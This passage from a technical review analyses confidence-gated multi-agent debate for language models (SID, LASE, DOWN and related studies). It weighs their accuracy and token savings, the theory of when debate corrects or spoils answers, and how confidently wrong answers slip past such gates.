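Compression raised accuracy by 2.2 points and cut token use by 27%. Adding the early-exit gate raised accuracy by another 5.2 points and cut the remaining tokens by 27%. The gate therefore accounts for most of the accuracy gain and a little under half of the token savings.

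A rough estimate of the skip rate follows from these ratios. If a skipped question uses 0.17 units and a debated one uses 0.73, a skip rate of s gives

0.17s + 0.73(1 − s) = 0.53,

so s is about 36%. The 5.2-point gain from skipping has to equal the harms avoided minus the corrections missed. Spread over 36% of the questions, that means debate would have caused a net loss on about one in seven of the answers SID was most confident about. This is a surprisingly high rate of damage, and differences between runs may explain part of the gain.

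The samples are also small. Chen and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset, and an accuracy near 45% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. The accuracies in the table are multiples of one-sixth of a percentage point, so they can't come from a single pass over 100 questions. They could be averages over six runs, which would reduce the randomness in the answers but would not make the questions more representative.

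The main tests covered seven subjects from the MATH benchmark and MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.1% alone with step-by-step reasoning, 39.5% with debate and 43.9% with SID. SID answered 35 more of the 800 questions correctly than debate did. It was ahead on every subject, by 2 to 7 questions out of 100, and that consistency is more convincing than any single result.

GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model, improved much more. It averaged 64.6% with step-by-step prompting, 66.6% when told to answer directly, and 80.1% with SID. The table has no result for ordinary debate. The closest comparison is DMAD, in which agents debate using different reasoning methods, and it scored 71.5%. The voting result looks wrong. Voting over three samples scored 57.3%, seven points below a single step-by-step answer, and on precalculus it got 23 questions right, compared with 44 for a single answer. Voting over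 samples from the same model would not normally do that much harm, so there may have been a problem with the sampling, the length limit or answer extraction.

The 80.1% is also hard to reconcile with SID's permissive threshold for reasoning models. On intermediate algebra, accuracy rose from 40% for a direct answer to 65%. If early exit returns the agent's first answer unchanged, at least 25 of the 100 questions must have gone to debate. Under the published threshold, the agent's first response to each of those questions would need to contain a token with a probability below about 1 in 200,000. That is possible in long reasoning texts, but SID may have used a different prompt or rule in this test.

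On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored 29% alone, 47% with debate and 54% with SID. LLaVA 1.6 13B scored 11%, 12% and 14%. Random guessing among four options should give about 25%, so many of LLaVA's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not read. Chen and colleagues mention that models often give a correct answer in the wrong format. Extra rounds could raise accuracy partly by giving a model another chance to format its answer correctly.

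The paper does not state which model or value of α was used in the physics example with an NLL max of 5.51. A different model or α could explain why that answer went to debate even though its score was below the threshold calculated earlier for Llama 3.1.

### LASE: one leader and three critics

Yoa and colleagues call the agent that answers first the leader. If its answer fails the gate, a Devil's Advocate questions its steps and looks for exceptions. The leader then revises its answer, and the gate tests it again. If the revision fails, a collaborator offers hints and the leader revises again. If that revision also fails, an expert consultant explains what the leader is missing, and the leader revises a last time. LASE stops as soon as an answer passes, so a question takes one, three, five or seven model calls.

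All the roles in LASE use the same underlying model with different prompts. The prompts forbid the three helpers from giving a final answer, so LASE uses the leader's latest answer without a vote. This makes LASE closer to revision under criticism than to the debates in DOWN and SID. It also limits what the helpers can do. Yoa and colleagues found cases in which the Devil's Advocate identified a real error and the leader accepted the criticism but still could not work out the right answer.

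The paper claims that LASE avoids debating questions the model knows nothing about, which it associates with maximum entropy. This conflicts with the gate, because high entropy is one of the two conditions that bring in the critics. With the entropy threshold of 0.5 used in the researchers' threshold tests, the critics receive every answer with entropy above 1.0, a group in which only 30.4% were right.

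The table compares LASE with a single answer, a vote over seven samples, and a two-round debate among three agents. The figures in brackets are tokens per question. MATH Level 5 contains the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH test set, and GSM-Symbolic contains 500 variations on GSM8K problems with different names and numbers.

| Model and test | Single answer | Vote | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
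| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH Level 5 | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH Level 5 | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |
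| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4% (300) | 94.8% (2,400) | 93.2% (5,900) | 94.8% (500) |

LASE was at least as accurate as every alternative in all six tests, and it used about a tenth of the tokens of a debate. Its lead over voting was often small, such as four questions on MATH-500 with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1-mini. Shuffling the order of the helpers in three further Gemini runs gave 86.6%, 86.8% and 87.2%, so LASE's results can vary by about three questions. Its advantage over voting in token use is much clearer, because voting used four to seven times as many tokens.

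On the 198 GPQA questions, LASE with Gemini reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for voting and 62.1% for debate. Its lead over voting was about five questions. On MATH-500, running LASE five times with Gemini and voting on the results gave 88.0%. This got eight more questions right than an ordinary seven-sample vote and used about the same number of tokens, 5,400 per question.

LASE used the critics more with a weaker model. On MATH-500, Llama 3 8B scored 25.7% alone, 31.8% with voting, 24.1% with debate and 32.9% with LASE. LASE used 4.6 times as many tokens as the single agent, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4.1-mini. It used about 30% fewer tokens than voting, a smaller saving than with GPT-4.1-mini.

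In LASE's run with GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, the threshold setting that matches the main result sent 113 questions (22.6%) to the critics. This produced a net gain of six correct answers, about one for every 19 questions sent. The critics added an average of 800 tokens per question across the whole set, or about 3,500 for each question they received. Including the first answer, those questions used about 4,500 tokens each on average, compared with 16,100 for a debate. The gate reduced the average across all questions further, to 1,800. LASE's tenfold saving therefore comes partly from replacing debate with criticism of one leader, and is not evidence that a gate on an ordinary debate would save as much.

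### Problems with LASE's baselines

GPT-4.1-mini scored 79.8% on the hardest MATH problems but only 73.0% on MATH-500, where it should do better because the set includes easier problems. In the HCP-MAD tests described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored above 86% on MATH-500 as single agents, compared with 73.0% and 80.0% in Yoa and colleagues' tests. Against a baseline of 86%, LASE's 87.2% with Gemini would be a gain of about one point instead of seven.

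The prompt may be part of the problem, because it requires the leader to put a plain number in the box, but some MATH problems have an interval or an expression as their answer. A scoring program could then mark correct reasoning wrong. If the critics got the leader to rewrite such an answer, LASE would gain accuracy without solving more problems.

Gemini's result on GSM-Symbolic is also surprising. LASE got 25 more questions right than the single agent, yet both averaged 400 tokens per question after rounding. Given the rounding, LASE could have used at most 100 more tokens per question, or 50,000 over the whole set. If a criticism and a revised solution use about 700 tokens, LASE could have called the critics on no more than about 70 questions. Its net correction rate on those questions would have to be more than a third, compared with only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500.

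The threshold tests contain some random variation too. Raising the minimum token probability from 0.50 to 0.60 lowered the share of questions sent to the critics from 21.4% to 21.2%. A stricter threshold can't let through more of the same answers, so each setting must have used newly generated ones. Changing the entropy threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gave accuracies of 73.8%, 74.2% and 74.1%. These differences amount to one or two questions, too few to justify choosing one threshold over another.

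### Savings and accuracy across the three systems

The next table compares the most informative results. Usage is in calls for DOWN and in tokens for the others. The share debated for SID is the estimate calculated above.

| Test | Share debated | Cost relative to a single agent | Cost relative to debate | Accuracy compared with a single agent | Accuracy compared with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
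| DOWN, MuSR, average of five models | 8% | 1.4 times | 24% | +1.4 points | +0.7 points |
| DOWN, StrategyQA, average of five models | 39% | 2.9 times | 49% | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| SID, MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | about 64% | 3.1 times | 53% | +9.2 points | +7.3 points |
| LASE, MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 1.8 times | 11% | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |

All three systems used much less compute than debating every question, and in these comparisons none was more than half a point less accurate. The savings come largely from how often the gate skips debate, so they would appear even if it chose questions at random. Accuracy depends on which questions the gate sends to debate and on what the agents then do, and the published tests rarely separate these two effects.

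SID's comparison of compression with and without early exit comes closest to showing that a gate itself improves accuracy, but it used one small model and one dataset. In DOWN's comparisons, the prompts and starting answers also differed. Yoa and colleagues use a version of LASE that always calls the critics in a proof about cost, but they don't report its accuracy. LASE's gains over ordinary debate therefore reflect both the gate and the change from debate to criticism.

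A better experiment would run debate once on every question and save both the first and the final answers. The researchers could then calculate what any confidence threshold would have achieved on the same answers, and compare that result with a gate that skips the same number of questions at random. This would take no more computation than the always-debate baseline that all three papers already include for at least some models.

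The papers also don't test the three systems against one another. SID and LASE both ran on MATH problems and MMLU-Pro, but with different models, and DOWN shares no dataset with either. Comparing SID's nine-point gain with Llama 3.1 8B to LASE's one-point gain with GPT-4.1-mini is therefore weak evidence about which design is better.

Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the newest, GPT-OSS-20B, came out in August 2025. More recent models make few mistakes on problems like those in MATH-500 and GSM-Symbolic. With these models, a well-calibrated gate would skip debate on most questions and save nearly all the computation it requires, but the remaining debates would have few wrong answers to correct.

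## Does low confidence identify the questions debate would fix?

Sending low-confidence answers to debate assumes that the single agent is wrong and that debate will correct it. Most of the calibration results above test only the first assumption. Debate can fail to correct a wrong answer, because some questions are too hard for every agent in the group.

A little algebra separates the two predictions. At a given level of confidence, let w be the chance that the single-agent answer is wrong, r the chance that debate corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that debate spoils a right one. The expected net gain from a debate is

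w × r − (1 − w) × d.

In the earlier 1,000-question example, 144 of the 300 debated answers were wrong and debate corrected 36 of them, so w is 0.48 and r is 0.25. Debate also made 12 of the 156 right answers wrong, so d is about 0.08. The net gain is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08 correct answers per debate. The ideal decision rule compares this gain with the price of a debate.

If r and d are the same at every level of confidence, the net gain still rises as confidence falls, because w rises. A confidence gate would then find more errors per debate, but it would be no better than chance at identifying which errors debate can correct.

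### Exchange among identical agents

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a reason to expect corrections and harms to cancel out. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

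Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five are right. Adding these answers to each agent's weights gives 9 and 6, and the probability is still 0.6. If all five are right, the probability rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. The average over all possible rounds stays at 0.6. This makes the probability a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

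More generally, take an agent with total weight S that gives the right answer with probability p. If it reads N answers from agents that are right with average probability q, its expected probability after the round is

(S × p + N × q) / (S + N).

This equals p when q equals p, as it does when identical agents all read one another, which is the usual arrangement in a debate among copies of one model. The formula also shows that an agent can gain only if the agents whose answers it reads are right more often than it is. Even with different agents, the group's pooled probability of being right stays constant on average if they all read one another and have equal total weights.

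The expected gain from debate is zero whether p is 0.5 or 0.95. With a total weight of 10 and five agents, one round typically moves the probability by about 7 points when p is 0.5 and 3 points when it is 0.95. A gate that sent only low-confidence questions to debate would then select the ones on which debate changes the most answers, but debate would turn as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Skipping the other questions would save computation without changing an agent's expected accuracy.

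Choi and colleagues tested the theory, which predicts that average accuracy stays flat across rounds, with five Qwen 2.5 7B agents. Between rounds one and five, the agents' average accuracy stayed at 80.2% on professional medicine questions, as predicted, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K. The same model working alone scored 87.1% on GSM8K, about ten points above the round-one average. If the agents first read one another's answers in round one, that exchange lowered their accuracy, which the theory does not predict.

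Another test used a version of debate that locks in an agent's answer as soon as it is right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the right answer, but the difference indicates roughly how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon right answers.

### What one correct response can do

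Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, each agent weighs several "concepts", or ways of understanding the question, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The probability of a concept θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × the product of P(response | θ) over all the responses.

They assume that the right concept makes both the question and a right answer more likely than any other concept does. They also assume that no agent rules out the right concept in advance and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. A response is "strongly consistent" with the right concept if it is more likely under that concept than under any other.

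Their first theorem is that agents are more often right in the next round if the responses they read include at least one strongly consistent response than if they include none. The second is that debate beats a majority vote on the initial answers if at least one initial response is strongly consistent.

The first theorem compares two pools within the same round, so it does not show that accuracy rises from one round to the next. It also requires the other responses in the two pools to be similar, which is not among the listed assumptions. Suppose two concepts start out equally likely. One response is twice as likely under the right concept, and two others are each three times as likely under the wrong one. The combined odds for the right concept are 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 2 to 9, which gives it an 18% chance. Three uninformative responses would have left it at 50%. Confident errors can therefore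 outweigh a correct response even in this model.

Hu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not be independent if they copy one another or share strong biases. If several agents share a mistake, an agent that treats each repetition as new evidence becomes too confident in it.

The experiments used seven agents and up to ten rounds, with several models and datasets. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets, including a rise from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can judge how well responses follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks. On another judging benchmark, the seven agents in a group soon tended to be either all right or all wrong.

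In both theories, the outcome depends on what the other agents contribute, and the first agent's confidence is only indirect evidence of that. Its confidence may be low because it gives similar probabilities to the right answer and one alternative, in which case another copy has a good chance of producing the right answer. Its confidence may also be low because it can't solve the problem, in which case the other copies probably can't either. The least likely token can have the same probability in both cases.

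### LASE's guarantee

Yoa and colleagues use both theories to justify LASE, the system in which critics comment on one leader's answer. They prove that

accuracy of LASE ≥ accuracy of the leader alone + P(uncertain) × ρ × δ.

P(uncertain) is the share of questions that fail the gate. On those questions, ρ (rho) is the minimum chance that the critics supply a "correct seed", a response that points towards the right answer, and δ (delta) is the minimum gain in accuracy when they do. If 20% of questions fail the gate, the critics supply a seed on half of those, and a seed adds 20 percentage points, then the guaranteed gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or two percentage points overall.

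Answers that pass the gate stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the uncertain questions. Accuracy is at least δ higher on at least a share ρ of these and, by assumption, no lower on the rest. Multiplying the share of questions that are uncertain by ρ and δ gives the bound.

The proof never uses the calibration assumption that Yoa and colleagues tested on MATH-500. "Uncertain" could stand for any event that decides which questions go to the critics. For example, a gate that picked 20% of questions at random would have the same bound, with ρ and δ measured on those questions. If ρ and δ were the same as on low-confidence questions, the two gates would have the same guaranteed gain.

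The bound alone therefore does not show that confidence selects questions better than chance. For that, ρ × δ would have to be larger on low-confidence questions, but the theorem assumes only that ρ and δ are positive. If both were constant across questions, the bound would be largest with no gate, because every question would then go to the critics.

The no-harm assumption is also stronger than its name suggests. It requires LASE to be at least as accurate on uncertain questions without a seed as the leader is, on average, on all uncertain questions. Suppose the critics supply a seed on half of the uncertain questions, and the leader alone is right on 60% of those and 40% of the rest, for an average of 50%. If the leader keeps its answers when there is no seed, LASE's accuracy on those questions is 40%, and the assumption fails even though no answer got worse. Comparing LASE with the leader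 on only the questions without a seed would fix this and leave the bound unchanged.

Measuring ρ is also difficult, because LASE's prompts forbid the critics from giving the final answer. Yoa and colleagues suggest that targeted criticism can substitute for a correct seed. This is plausible, but if so, there is no clear test for whether a given criticism counts as a correct seed.

They also argue that the neutrality result does not apply to LASE because only the leader reads the others' messages. This removes the condition that Choi and colleagues used to prove neutrality, but it does not prove that LASE improves accuracy. By the formula above, the leader improves on average only if the agents it reads are right more often than it is, and LASE's critics may not be, since they use the same underlying model as the leader.

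As evidence, Yoa and colleagues point out that all of LASE's gains come from the uncertain questions. That would be true of any gate, even a random one, because skipped answers never change. The earlier threshold tests with GPT-4.1-mini are more informative. At a minimum token probability of 0.80, the critics added a net 5.3 right answers per 100 questions they received. Raising the threshold to 0.95 sent them extra questions on which the leader was more confident, and the net gain on those was about 4.5 per 100. The difference could be chance, and it is little evidence that criticism helps much more where confidence is lowest.

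### Corrections and harms at each level of disagreement

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, measured more directly where debate helps. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 150 GSM8K problems and 300 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts from supplied passages. Each model answered every question in three ways, each limited to 960 generated tokens.

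The greedy method produces one answer by always taking the most likely token. The vote uses three sampled answers of up to 320 tokens each. In the debate, two agents each write an initial answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator decides, making seven calls in total. The last column of the table counts a question as right if at least one of the three methods got it right.

| Model and test | Greedy | Vote | Debate | Any of the three |
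|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

Despite the equal ceiling, Llama typically generated 26 tokens on MuSiQue for all three votes together and 518 for a debate. The votes, at about nine tokens each, contained almost no written reasoning, so some of the debate's corrections may come from longer reasoning rather than from the exchange between debaters. On GSM8K, the 192-token limit on each debater's initial answer may explain part of Llama's poor result. Ministral's vote was also much worse than its greedy answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi suspect the sampling temperature, but the shorter limit per answer could have contributed.

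They then grouped the MuSiQue questions by vote entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 1.58 when all three votes differ and below 1 otherwise. A correction is a wrong voted answer that debate makes right, and a harm is a right voted answer that debate makes wrong. The percentages below are based on the number of wrong or right voted answers in each group, calculated from the published accuracies.

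| Model and vote | Questions | Vote right | Corrections | Harms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unanimous | 127 | 66 | 17 of 61 wrong (28%) | 18 of 66 right (27%) | −1 |
| Llama, two to one | 99 | 43 | 14 of 56 wrong (25%) | 17 of 43 right (40%) | −3 |
| Llama, all different | 74 | 12 | 16 of 62 wrong (26%) | 2 of 12 right (17%) | +14 |
| Ministral, unanimous | 98 | 72 | 5 of 26 wrong (19%) | 8 of 72 right (11%) | −3 |
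| Ministral, two to one | 109 | 57 | 8 of 52 wrong (15%) | 16 of 57 right (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral, all different | 93 | 18 | 14 of 75 wrong (19%) | 9 of 18 right (50%) | +5 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong votes and a sixth of Ministral's, and these rates barely changed with disagreement. Vote entropy was therefore a good predictor of whether the vote was wrong (w), but a poor predictor of whether debate would fix a wrong vote (r).

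Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi conclude that debate is safe on high-entropy questions. Debate did turn Llama's right answers into wrong ones less often there, on 2.7% of all questions in the group, compared with 14% and 17% in the other groups. But much of that difference arises because a vote with three different answers is rarely right, so debate has few right answers to change. When Ministral's vote was right despite three different answers, debate made it wrong half the time.

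Debate still had a clear net benefit for Llama when all three votes differed, with 16 corrections and 2 harms. If corrections and harms were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 760 tries. Ministral's split of 14 to 9 is much weaker evidence, because one at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time.

### How much the gate gained

The simplest gate triggers debate only when all three votes differ, which happens on 25% of questions for Llama and 31% for Ministral. Llama's best fixed policy was to debate every question. Compared with that policy, the gate missed 31 corrections but avoided 35 harms, raising accuracy from 43.7% to 45.0%. Ministral's best fixed policy was to always use the vote, and the gate raised accuracy from 49.0% to 50.7%.

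The 95% confidence intervals are −3.7 to +5.3 points for Llama and −1.7 to +4.0 for Ministral, and both include zero. Combining the models gives a gain of 1.6 points, which is still not statistically significant.

An oracle that always made the right choice between vote and debate would gain 12.3 points for Llama and 9.0 for Ministral. The gate recovered 11% and 19% of those gains, respectively. Probably no gate could recover all of the rest, because the votes and most of the debate involve random sampling. If two independent runs of the same method each have a 50% chance of being right, at least one is right 75% of the time, so an oracle choosing between them would appear to gain 25 points even though the method is the same.

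Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also trained classifiers on vote entropy, the margin of the vote, and the lengths of the question and its passages. None beat the simple gate. One classifier, a set of decision trees, sent no questions to debate for either model, so its accuracy was the same as the vote's. Hu et al. attribute its failure to overfitting, but debate corrected only 16% of Llama's votes and 9% of Ministral's, so always predicting "no correction" would have looked accurate during training.

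### The 66% figure

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's table for Llama lists 47 helpful debates, of which 17 (36%) followed a unanimous vote and 14 (30%) followed a two-to-one split. The abstract and the list of contributions combine these two groups and mislabel the resulting 66% as cases where voting was "unanimous but wrong". The body of the paper correctly describes the 31 debates as cases with an entropy of 1 or less, and the discussion gives 36% for strict unanimity.

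The figure also applies only to Llama. For Ministral, 13 of the 27 helpful debates (48%) followed a unanimous or split vote, and only five of those votes were unanimous. Ministral's overall harm rate has a similar mismatch. The text gives 15.7%, but the table shows 33 harms in 300 questions, which is 11.0%. The table's counts agree with the overall accuracies.

This kind of gate can detect a two-to-one split, but not whether a unanimous vote is wrong. In this test, debating the split questions too would have reduced the number of right answers by three for Llama and eight for Ministral.

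Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi argue that no measure of disagreement could separate the helpful debates from the harmful ones, however many questions they tested. That follows for three votes, but taking more votes per question might reveal some of the uncertainty that three votes miss. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, three samples will all give that answer 51% of the time, and ten samples only 11%.

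### A self-critique that always changed the answer

Three matching votes don't reveal whether the shared answer is wrong, so Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tried asking the model to challenge its own answers. For each of Llama's 127 unanimous MuSiQue answers, they used one extra call to show the model its answer and ask for exactly one reason it might be wrong. The model then had to either change the answer or keep it. If it changed wrong answers more often than right ones, its choice could help decide when to debate.

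The model changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. Debate would have corrected 17 of the 127 (13.4%), but because the model changed every answer, its choice to keep or change an answer could not identify those 17.

The model may give way whenever a prompt challenges it. Or, having just written a reason why the answer might be wrong, it may have completed the response format in the most natural way. A prompt asking for a reason why the answer might be right could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not test one. The model may also have often lacked the evidence it needed to defend a right answer, because the prompt included only the first 2,000 characters of the supporting passages. The passages run to about 2,000 tokens, so most of the text was missing.

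iMAD used self-critique more successfully. Its classifier draws on the wording of the critique, which can be informative even if the model's decision is always the same. On GSM8K it debated correctable errors far more often than uncorrectable ones, which suggests that some signals can predict r as well as w.

### Debating relations between arguments

A gate had a clearer effect in a study of argument structure. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. For each pair, the system decided whether the first statement supports the second, attacks it, or is unrelated to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimated the probability of each label. If the highest probability was above a threshold, the system accepted that label. Otherwise, two copies of the same model each argued for one of the two most likely labels over two rounds,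 and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the debate.

Debating every pair improved 249 predictions and worsened 236, a net gain of 13. Debating only the 332 pairs (14%) with confidence below 0.70 improved 84 predictions and worsened 48, a net gain of 36. A difference that large among 132 changes is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers chose the threshold after trying several on the same pairs.

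If both results come from the same debates, debate would have improved 165 of the 2,075 pairs that the gate skipped and harmed 188. Debate improved 25% of the low-confidence predictions and 8% of the others. Even so, two-thirds of the improvements were among the skipped pairs, almost exactly the share that the entropy gate missed with Llama.

The main score in this study is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the system finds. The gated system scored 0.585, compared with 0.562 for the manager alone and 0.561 for full debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 when it judged every pair without a debate. Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the gated system's small lead over that result was significant.

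Macro F1 gives the 42 pairs labelled as attacks the same weight as the roughly 1,600 unrelated pairs, so a few attack pairs can change it substantially. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%. Macro F1 fell to 0.571, but weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, rose from 0.672 to 0.680.

A second breakdown is hard to reconcile with the first. Baba and Chudziak report 54 improvements and 41 harms where the manager's confidence margin was below 0.6. If the margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities, every pair with a top probability of 0.70 or less has a margin of at most 0.55. The low-margin group should therefore contain at least the 84 improvements found by the gate, not 54.

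### Why the two studies may differ

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do, because in both, debate had a net benefit mainly where the first answer was uncertain. Baba and Chudziak do not give the manager's accuracy at each confidence level, so the higher improvement rate among uncertain pairs could mean that errors among them were easier to correct, or just that there were more errors.

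The debates also differed in how likely they were to include the right answer. When there are three possible labels and a debater argues for each of the top two, one side will usually defend the right label. That comes close to the condition in Hu, Tan and colleagues' theory. But a MuSiQue answer can be any name, date or phrase, and two 8-billion-parameter agents may never mention the right one.

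The argument study also differed from the MuSiQue debates in its judge. The same small model played every role in the MuSiQue debates, while the argument study used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini had a higher macro F1 than the manager, so the study brought in a model that was more often right, as the formula from Choi and colleagues requires for a gain. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving uncertain cases to a better model. Sending the same 332 pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro without a debate would have shown how much the debate itself added.

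The two studies also started from different answers. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi compared debate with a vote of three, which may already have removed some one-off mistakes, while Baba and Chudziak compared it with a single prediction. A debate that starts from one answer has more easy errors to correct.

Neither study tested minimum log-likelihood. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi had no access to token probabilities, and the argument study relied on probabilities that the manager estimated. The calibration results for LASE show that minimum log-likelihood can predict w. Running debate once on every question, as suggested earlier, could also show whether minimum log-likelihood predicts r.

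## Questions skipped because the model is confidently wrong

In LASE's calibration test, 14.5% of the most confident answers were wrong, and a confidence gate would accept answers like these without debate.

### How a wrong answer gets a high score

A false answer has a high minimum log-likelihood if the model gave every token in it a high probability. If a model has learned the wrong opening year for a building and gives that year a probability of 0.97, the answer "It opened in 1937" can have a minimum log-likelihood of about −0.03.

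*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) describes several sources of error, and a gate should handle some better than others. One source is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The paper's theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A gate can often catch such errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that no single date had a high probability. Falsehoods in the training text are harder to catch, because a model that has read the same false claim many times may repeat it with near certainty.

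A model can also be confidently wrong because it misreads the question, even if it has learned nothing false about the subject. If a problem asks for the radius of a circle and the model works out the diameter, every step can be correct and predictable, so the working and the answer may contain no low-probability tokens.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can weaken calibration further. Suppose a model's evidence supports answer A with probability 0.4 and answers B and C with 0.3 each. Pretraining rewards the model for matching those probabilities. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one instead favours always answering A. That scores 0.40 points on average, while drawing answers in proportion to the evidence scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is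 still wrong 60% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured this with three Qwen3 models in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. On the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, but its expected calibration error fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from about 97% to 99%, and the error fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence. Training on labelled answers without written reasoning reached 81.3% accuracy and cut the error to 6.0 points. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the weakness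 of answer-only scores described earlier, which is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer before it is scored.

Larger models may also give their errors higher probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined short factual answers that started with a wrong token even though the model gave the right answer's possible first tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2. The wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion in Qwen models tuned to follow instructions, but stayed near 0.30 in models without that tuning. No wrong token in this set can have a probability above 0.8, so a gate with a cut-off of 0.9 would send all these answers to debate. The errors that pass such a gate are those where the model gives the right answer almost no probability.

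A gate relies on how confidence ranks answers, and that ranking can survive this loss of calibration. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave its responses, but right responses still had higher average probabilities than wrong ones. An operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but this is difficult when nearly all the scores are close to 1. The best part of the response to score may also change. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tracked a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning and found that confidence barely differed between right and wrong responses at the start of the response, but differed clearly once the model had chosen a line of reasoning.

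### How often confident errors occur

Studies of confident errors report the share of confident answers that are wrong, like LASE's 14.5%, or the share of wrong answers that are confident. The second percentage indicates how many of the model's errors a confidence gate would let through without debate.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured confident errors on questions to which the model knew the answer. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, put a short preface before each one, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They then chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. Instruction tuning made models more confident in their errors. About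 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors were above 0.9.

These figures leave out falsehoods that a model has firmly learned, because the researchers excluded questions the model could not answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) treats such falsehoods as a separate category of confident error. It reports rates of 9% to 43% for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it knows the answer.

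In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) covered both kinds by checking whether the model repeated its errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all agreed in meaning with the model's original wrong answer. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Token probabilities were poor at detecting self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 46% to 63% across four models and two question sets, compared with 65% to 86% for inconsistent errors. They combined the probabilities of all the tokens, so taking the minimum instead might do somewhat better or worse.

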